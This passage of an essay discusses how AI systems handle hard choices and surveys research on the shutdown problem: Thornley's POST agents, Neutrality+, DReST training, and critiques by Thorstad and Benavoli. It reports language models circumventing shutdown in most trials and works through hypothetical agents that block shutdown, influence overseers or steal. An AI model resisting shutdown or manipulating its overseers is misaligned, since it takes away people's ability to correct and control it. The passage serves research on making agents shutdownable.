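An assistant must recognise a choice as hard before it can return it to people. In the Parity Framework, the algorithm identifies hard choices using criteria that people have chosen. Chang wants experts on values to work with experts on each kind of decision, and to build separate small models for situations in which different things matter, such as hiring for a factory and hiring for a university. This gives the experts considerable influence, because a committee never sees the choices that their model treats as easy. Wang sees a similar problem in training a system on hard choices that people have labelled. He doubts that ordinary people can label them reliably, so a small group of experts would have to do it, and they would be neither representative nor democratically legitimate.

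Disagreement among human decision-makers doesn't settle the question either. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein regard much of the variation in prison sentences and foster placements as noise, meaning unwanted scatter around a correct answer. Chang replies that some of these cases may have several acceptable answers. If two judges place similar children in different kinds of home, a designer who treats the difference as noise will average their decisions, while one who treats it as a hard choice will give the next case to a human. The record of placements fits both views, so the designer needs an assumption that isn't contained in the behaviour, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

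One safeguard is to let the people affected challenge the classification. If an assistant confidently recommends law, the woman can tell it that it has missed something, and it can reopen the question. But this works only if the assistant says which trade-offs it made. A challenge is also harder for a foster child or a job applicant, who doesn't control the system and may never learn that someone else would have found the choice hard.

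How the system presents a choice can also influence the answer. Among other information, the hiring algorithm in Chang's example shows the committee that Arun is better for productivity and Bing for creativity. A committee that reads those labels is likely to debate the two qualities, and may not ask whether the firm should retrain Arun or change the job. Similarly, asking the woman whether $20,000 a year is worth ten more hours of work a week invites her to set an exchange rate between money and time, while asking which life she would be proud of invites a different kind of commitment. No wording is neutral, but an assistant can reduce its influence by asking in more than one way and treating conflicting answers as a sign that the gap in the person's preferences remains. The extra questions take time, so they are reasonable for a choice of career but not for one as minor as lunch.

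### When there is no time to ask

Chang accepts that her framework would make some AI systems too slow to be useful, and concludes that AI may be unsuitable for areas full of hard choices. Wang thinks this gives up too much. People often delegate decisions because they can't make them fast enough, as in self-driving cars, financial trading, and some uses in medicine and war.

People can still make some of these decisions in advance. In the liver transplant example, policymakers choose among the acceptable rules before any organ is available, and the chosen rule then ranks patients without delay. Committing to a rule can be as real as committing to a choice in a single case. The rule still fills gaps, but the people who chose it did so knowingly and can revise it. This defence fails when nobody foresaw the conflict. The system must then use a default, and its designers should be able to explain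 that default to the people who bear the risk, who are often not the system's users.

Wang also considers letting the AI system resolve the choice itself, which he distinguishes from picking an option. A person resolves a hard choice by forming, through deliberation, a preference they did not have before, as Sartre's student would if he came to see himself as someone who fights. Humans can do this by reconsidering their aims. According to Wang, no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in a comparable way, because even systems that modify their own rewards follow rules that humans designed. He calls this the resolution problem, and it would remain even if a system could recognise every hard choice.

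Wang doesn't claim that engineers should try to solve it. An AI that could resolve hard choices might be useful where asking is too slow and a random choice seems inappropriate, and it might be easier to hold accountable than a coin toss. But its objectives could drift away from those of its users, its decisions would be harder to interpret, and people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. Wang doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. For a choice like the woman's, they seem not to, because an assistant that came to prefer law through its own deliberation would have made a commitment that she would have to live with.

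## Agents designed to lack some preferences

Some researchers want to design AI systems whose own preferences are incomplete. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs will let people switch it off, even if its other goals turn out to be bad.

### Why an agent might interfere with its off switch

Thornley had earlier proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Such an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the theorem's six assumptions:

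- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It favours a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't mind how a lottery divides the chances among prizes it is indifferent between.
- It plans by working out what it would choose at each later step.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

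Suppose the agent has no objection to tampering with its shutdown button, and prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running to the one it expects if someone shuts it down. It has a 50% chance of continuing to run if it leaves the button alone and a 90% chance if it interferes. It interferes because that makes the outcome it prefers more likely. An agent that preferred shutdown would press the button itself for the same reason. Only an agent with no preference either way can be relied on to leave the button alone.

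Thornley's second result is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack one only when two options are exactly tied, and the slightest improvement to either option breaks the tie. If its preferences have a gap there, it can still lack a preference after the improvement. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, point out that the various theorems about incentives to prevent or cause shutdown all assume complete preferences, so they might not apply to agents with gaps.

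Thorstad doubts that the theorem reveals much danger. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. It learns from the request that people expect something to go wrong. An agent that cares about people's wishes wouldn't be indifferent to tampering after such a request. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to be reliably averse to tampering. Thorstad answers that they would need this training only if they otherwise cared very little about what people want.

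Experimental evidence on whether language models resist shutdown is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When told to allow it, o3 and GPT-5 resisted in 2% of trials or fewer, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Thorstad reports that researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

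### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's remedy is a pattern he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible course of events, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories with the same length, but none between trajectories with different lengths. For example, an agent that earns money for its user might prefer earning $3 in one step to earning $2 in one step, but have no preference between earning $2 in one step and earning $5 in two steps.

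These missing preferences can't all be ties, for the same reason as in the small-improvement test. The agent prefers $5 in two steps to $4 in two steps, but has no preference between $2 in one step and either of those.

Outside simple test environments, an agent chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley argues that a competent agent never treats any trajectory length as impossible. If it did, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept absurd bets against that length. Resisting shutdown might give the agent a 99% chance of a long run and a 1% chance of a short one, while allowing shutdown might reverse those odds. Both options include the same possible lengths, so POST doesn't require the agent to choose between them at random.

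Sometimes one option includes a length that the other doesn't. For example, the agent might seem to have good reason to prefer a certain $3 in one step to a lottery with a two-thirds chance of $2 in one step and a one-third chance of $5 in two steps. By the agent's own preferences, the $3 is usually better and never worse. But if the agent always reasoned this way, its preferences would form a cycle. In the table, the outcome depends on the roll of a die.

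| Option | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, one step | $3, one step | $3, one step |
| B | $2, one step | $2, one step | $5, two steps |
| C | $1, one step | $4, two steps | $4, two steps |
| D | $3, two steps | $3, two steps | $3, two steps |
| E | $5, one step | $2, two steps | $2, two steps |
| F | $4, one step | $4, one step | $1, two steps |

Each option is better than the next for two of the three pairs of rolls, and the agent can't rank them for the third. F is better than A in the same way, which completes the cycle. The woman choosing a career had to reject a similar principle about coin tosses. Thornley assumes that if an agent had any preferences between options whose lengths only partly overlap, it would have them in clear cases like these. Those preferences would be cyclic, so he concludes that the agent has no preferences between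 such options.

### From POST to ignoring the odds of shutdown

Thornley then assumes that competent agents won't pay to change the odds among options when they have no preference between them. For example, if a wheel is about to choose your free ice cream and you have no preference among its flavours, you wouldn't pay a dollar to make pistachio more likely. Under this assumption, a POST agent won't pay to move probability from short runs to long ones.

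He calls this result Neutrality. Suppose two options give some chance to the same set of lengths. If the agent weakly prefers the first option given each of those lengths, and strictly prefers it given at least one, it chooses the first option, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose a money-making agent will run for one step or two. It can earn $1 immediately or make an investment that pays $3, but only in the second step. Taking the dollar is better if the agent runs for one step and investing is better if it runs for two, so Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent takes.

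A stronger condition, Neutrality+, settles such cases. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

where u_l(X) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l, and each sum covers all the possible lengths. An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option in question. A Neutrality+ agent leaves the probabilities out.

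To derive this condition, Thornley assumes that, among lotteries of the same length, the agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The designer also has to put the utilities for different lengths on a common scale. Besides Neutrality, the proof uses transitivity and a weak form of independence. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility at either length, the proof works as follows for the investment.

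1. Investing has a utility of 0 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Let P be a lottery with equal chances of a short run worth 0 and a long run worth 2.5. P is no better than investing at either length and worse at one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers investing.
2. Let Q be a lottery with equal chances of a short run worth 1.2 and a long run worth 1.3. Q adds 1.2 to the short run and takes 1.2 from the long one. On the common scale these changes cancel out, so the agent is indifferent between P and Q.
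3. Taking the dollar has a utility of 1 at either length. Q is better at both, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Q.
4. By transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the dollar.

Investing also has the higher total, 3 compared with 2 for the dollar. Whenever one option has the higher total, we can lower that total slightly and then move the option's utility between lengths until it beats the other option at every length.

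Now suppose an agent can block its own shutdown at a small cost.

| Option | Utility of a short run | Utility of a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected utility | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 4 | 50% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Block shutdown | 1.9 | 3.9 | 90% | 3.7 | 5.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser blocks shutdown because a long run is worth more and blocking makes a long run more likely. A Neutrality+ agent does not block shutdown, because blocking would leave it 0.1 worse off at each run length. It gives no weight to the higher chance of a long run, even if blocking raises that chance to 99.9%.

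The designer can still make the agent plan as if long runs were likely. If the common scale gives long runs nine times the weight of short ones, leaving the button alone is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8 and blocking is worth 3.7. The difference is 0.1 for any fixed weights that sum to one. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing she does affects her chance of dying at any moment. She would still invest for the future but spend nothing on living longer. The agent doesn't need this false belief, because it can know how its actions affect shutdown and have no preference about the result.

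Once the agent satisfies Neutrality+, it has complete preferences over all lotteries that include the same lengths. If Thornley is right that competent agents only ever choose between such lotteries, then after training the agent won't have to choose between options it doesn't rank. The gaps in its preferences still matter because they led it to ignore the odds of shutdown.

### Where the agent might still resist

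The argument covers cases in which resisting shutdown would leave the agent worse off at some trajectory length and no better off at any other. Thornley thinks nearly all cases are like this, because resistance uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. One exception is accidental resistance. An agent that wants to make paperclips might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Installing several off switches in different places would make such an accident unlikely to prevent shutdown.

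A more troubling exception arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose that allowing shutdown is worth 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one. If the agent resists and still gets shut down early, it achieves 0. If it resists and survives, it concludes that it is powerful and expects to achieve 10. Allowing shutdown totals 4 and resisting totals 10, so a Neutrality+ agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so he expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting and to fail almost every time. He also expects that surviving without resisting would often be better news, since it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent continue. Both replies are guesses about what future agents will believe, and the proof doesn't guarantee either.

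The agent may also have a reason to commit itself in advance. Suppose it is about to see the result of a fair coin toss. On heads, it will run for three steps and earn $2 in total. On tails, it has a four in five chance of stopping after two steps with $2, and otherwise runs for a third step and earns $5. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the coin lands tails, which reduces the chance of stopping early to one in five.

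A two-step run earns $2 with or without the robot. Three-step runs earn $2.50 on average without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because more of them follow tails when the robot is built. The Neutrality+ agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1, because the averages for the two run lengths then add up to $4.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it.

Thornley concludes that designers can discourage such commitments by making them expensive, and that an agent would usually make them openly because hiding them costs more. But how expensive they must be depends on the stakes. The agent in this example would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot, or up to about $42 if the third step after tails earned $300 instead of $3.

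The same feature makes these agents violate independence, because mixing in another lottery can change the average value of a long run. An agent might want to alter its own preferences to avoid money pumps that exploit these violations, but Thornley expects self-modification to be difficult, resource-intensive and easy to notice.

### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary training rewards an agent for achieving more, so it learns to extend its run whenever that helps. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues proposed a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent faces the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. The more often it has chosen a particular run length, the less reward it gets for choosing that length again.

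In their experiments, the agent collects coins. In round i, a coin of value c earns

r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here k is the number of available lengths, a is how often the agent chose the current length in earlier rounds, and m is the highest total value of coins it could collect at that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent can choose a short run, where the best coin is worth 2, or a long run, where the best coin is worth 4. In the first four rounds it chose the short run three times and the long run once. In the fifth round, (i − 1)/k is 4/2 = 2. The agent would earn 0.9^(3 − 2) × 2/2 = 0.90 for taking the best coin in the short run, and 0.9^(1 − 2) × 4/4 = 1.11 for taking the best coin in the long run. If it took a coin worth only 2 in the long run, it would earn half as much, about 0.56.

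Dividing by m removes the long run's advantage, while the other factor rewards varying the length. An agent with a memory could alternate between lengths, but one without a memory does best by choosing each length at random with equal probability. Over two rounds, an agent that always chooses the same length and takes the best coin earns 1.949, while one that chooses at random earns 2.001 on average. Thornley, Roman and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises the reward over several rounds chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each length.

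### What the tests found

The 2025 experiments trained only simple agents in a single gridworld, a small grid of squares that an agent moves around. Cullen and colleagues tested whether DReST also works for neural networks in situations they haven't seen. Their gridworlds had at most 25 squares, with coins, walls and a button that delayed shutdown. The agents trained on 976 of these gridworlds and were then tested on 200 new ones, none of which was a rotated or reflected version of a training grid. The researchers used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C.

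They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Each prompt described two coins and a button that allowed more time to act. The model chose from five possible actions and could reach the more valuable coin only by pressing the button. Training used 400 prompts with coins worth up to 25, and the test used 1,000 prompts with coins worth 30 to 55.

The neutrality score measures how evenly an agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Default agents were trained with the ordinary reward, which is based on coins collected.

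| System tested | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agents, PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gridworld agents, A2C | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.96 |

Cullen and colleagues report a usefulness of 0.75 for the A2C agents trained with DReST in their summary, and 0.742 in their detailed results. A neutrality of 0.75 is less even than it sounds, since an agent would get this score by choosing one length about 79% of the time. According to Cullen and colleagues, the theoretical argument applies as long as the agent chooses with some real randomness.

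The DReST agents were also more useful than the default agents in the new gridworlds, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. This result surprised the researchers. The default agents had done better on the training grids, where they scored 0.95 with PPO and the DReST agents scored 0.89. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly stops an agent from memorising the training grids. Another possible explanation is that short runs are easier to play well in an unfamiliar grid, and the DReST agents chose a different mix of run lengths.

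These are very small tests. The gridworld agents were trained on laptops, and the three-billion-parameter language model answered variations of a single multiple-choice question. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for agents doing long, realistic tasks.

Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 prompts about influencing a human overseer. In their example, leaving the overseer alone gives a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late shutdown with 46 coins. Influencing the overseer gives a 25% chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a late shutdown with 30 coins. Influencing the overseer has a higher expected value (24.5 coins rather than 23.5) but yields fewer coins whether the shutdown is early or late. The default model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time.

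This is a large improvement, but a Neutrality+ agent would never choose influence here, because the totals are 67 and 38. A rate of 47% is what we would expect from a model that had learned to pick between two answers at random. The training may therefore have taught the model to vary its answers without teaching it to ignore the odds of shutdown. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+ to future work.

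### What the user loses

Thorstad objects that POST agents give up the benefits of running longer. When a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4, a default agent always collects 4, while an agent that chooses either length with equal probability collects 3 on average. If the second coin is worth 1,000, the random agent collects 501 on average, 499 less than the default agent. This gap grows without limit as the second coin becomes more valuable, but both agents still score 1.0 for usefulness, because the score only compares runs of the same length.

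Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. An agent that maximised the total value of its coins would have to prefer longer runs, which POST rules out. Thorstad accepts that they are open about this, but objects that the method makes agents much less capable in order to solve a problem that may be smaller than its designers fear.

He compares the agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

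Thornley had already considered a similar comparison, with a driver who pays $10 to stop someone from smashing his windscreen. Paying makes sense because the driver would rather lose $10 than the windscreen. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so refusing to pay isn't the mistake it would be for the driver. This defends the agent's reasoning well, but the user may well prefer the long run, and she bears the loss if the run is cut short.

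Thornley also concedes that his agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Stealing leads to an early shutdown 99% of the time, while working legally does so 1% of the time. The user can expect about $100 from legal work and $3 from stealing. But the agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more than legal work both when the agent is shut down early and when it keeps running.

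Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about whether it breaks the law, and do the same for any other bad behaviour they find. Designers would need to get only POST right the first time. He thinks this is easier than giving an agent entirely good goals, because POST is simple and designers can easily observe how long an agent runs. Cullen and colleagues call this a hypothesis they still have to test.

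Retraining can correct a preference for theft, but it can't make the agent value longer operation without undoing POST. This limitation is minor if people decide how long the agent runs and normally let it finish, since it still plans for the future. It matters more when the agent would have to act to get more time. For example, a neutral agent wouldn't spend even a minute explaining to its user why another hour of work would be worthwhile, unless the explanation was part of its task. The same disposition stops it from manipulating the user into leaving it on. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely dangerous resistance to shutdown is, which Thorstad and Thornley disagree about.

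### Giving shutdown instructions absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose a different solution in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They start with a robot whose utility is the sum of a score for its task and a fixed score for shutting down. If shutting down is always worth 5, the robot will resist shutdown when the task is worth 8, and will shut down when the task is worth 3, even if nobody has asked it to. The value of shutting down therefore has to depend on what a person has told the robot.

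If a robot gets a fixed bonus for obedience, a large enough gain on the task could still outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank options by obedience first and use the task only to break ties. The robot then prefers obeying and completing 2 units of work, written (1, 2), to disobeying and completing a million units, written (0, 1,000,000). Philosophers call this a lexicographic ranking because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

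This ranking can be complete, unlike the preferences of Thornley's agents, but it violates continuity, the axiom that lets a single number represent each option. It also avoids most of the loss that worries Thorstad, because the robot can value longer runs until somebody tells it to stop.

However, the robot has to learn what counts as an instruction and as obedience, which Benavoli and colleagues admit is hard to do from preference data. The priority must also cover attempts to stop people from giving the instruction. Otherwise, the robot could prevent people from giving it so that it can finish its task, without disobeying any order it receives.

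Giving obedience absolute priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Even a one in a billion reduction in the chance of missing an instruction would outweigh any amount of useful work, so the robot might spend all its time checking its microphone. Designers could treat very small differences in this chance as ties, but a series of small differences can add up to one that matters. The ranking might then not be transitive, like that of the coffee drinker who couldn't taste one extra lump of sugar.

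### Whether random choice reveals a gap

Cullen and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. By this definition, Tversky's first student, who chose one lottery over its neighbour 75% of the time, had no preference between them. The definition suits designers who care mainly about what an agent does, but it doesn't distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference, and neither does any record of forced choices.

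The small-improvement test can distinguish a gap from a tie, and the language model's results provide a rough version of it. In the test prompts, the long run's coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the short run's. If the model had been indifferent between the runs at one difference in value, a larger difference should have made it choose the long run every time. Instead, it chose fairly evenly between the two lengths at every difference, while always taking the better coin for the length it chose. This pattern fits a gap better than a tie.

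But the model may have learned to value variety, because DReST rewards it for varying its choices. Some people in the coin-toss experiments may likewise have mixed their bets because they liked mixing. Such an agent could have a complete ranking of the ways to mix short and long runs, with an even mix at the top. To check, researchers could give the model a 90% chance of a short run and let it pay one coin to make the odds even. An agent with a gap would keep the coin, but an agent that valued an even mix might pay, and might then also pay to interfere with its own shutdown.

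Both when the model pressed the button and when it didn't, it sometimes wrote that its choice was optimal. Neither explanation describes an agent without a preference. The explanations may just be text that sounds appropriate after the answer, which is similar to Wang's point about language models that call a choice hard.

Designers decide where the gaps in an agent's preferences should be and what counts as shutdown. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car hasn't shut down. The robot can then prefer to wait for a clear road, because being hit and staying safe can belong to runs of the same length. When designers put runs of different lengths on a common scale, they also choose how much a dollar in a short run counts against a dollar in a long one, an exchange rate like the one between income and free time.

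An assistant might wrongly fill the gap in the preferences of the woman choosing between law and philosophy. A POST agent can misrepresent its user in the opposite way, by lacking a preference that the user has. The user may much rather have $101 from a long run than $2 from a short one, but the designers have deliberately left that preference out of the agent.
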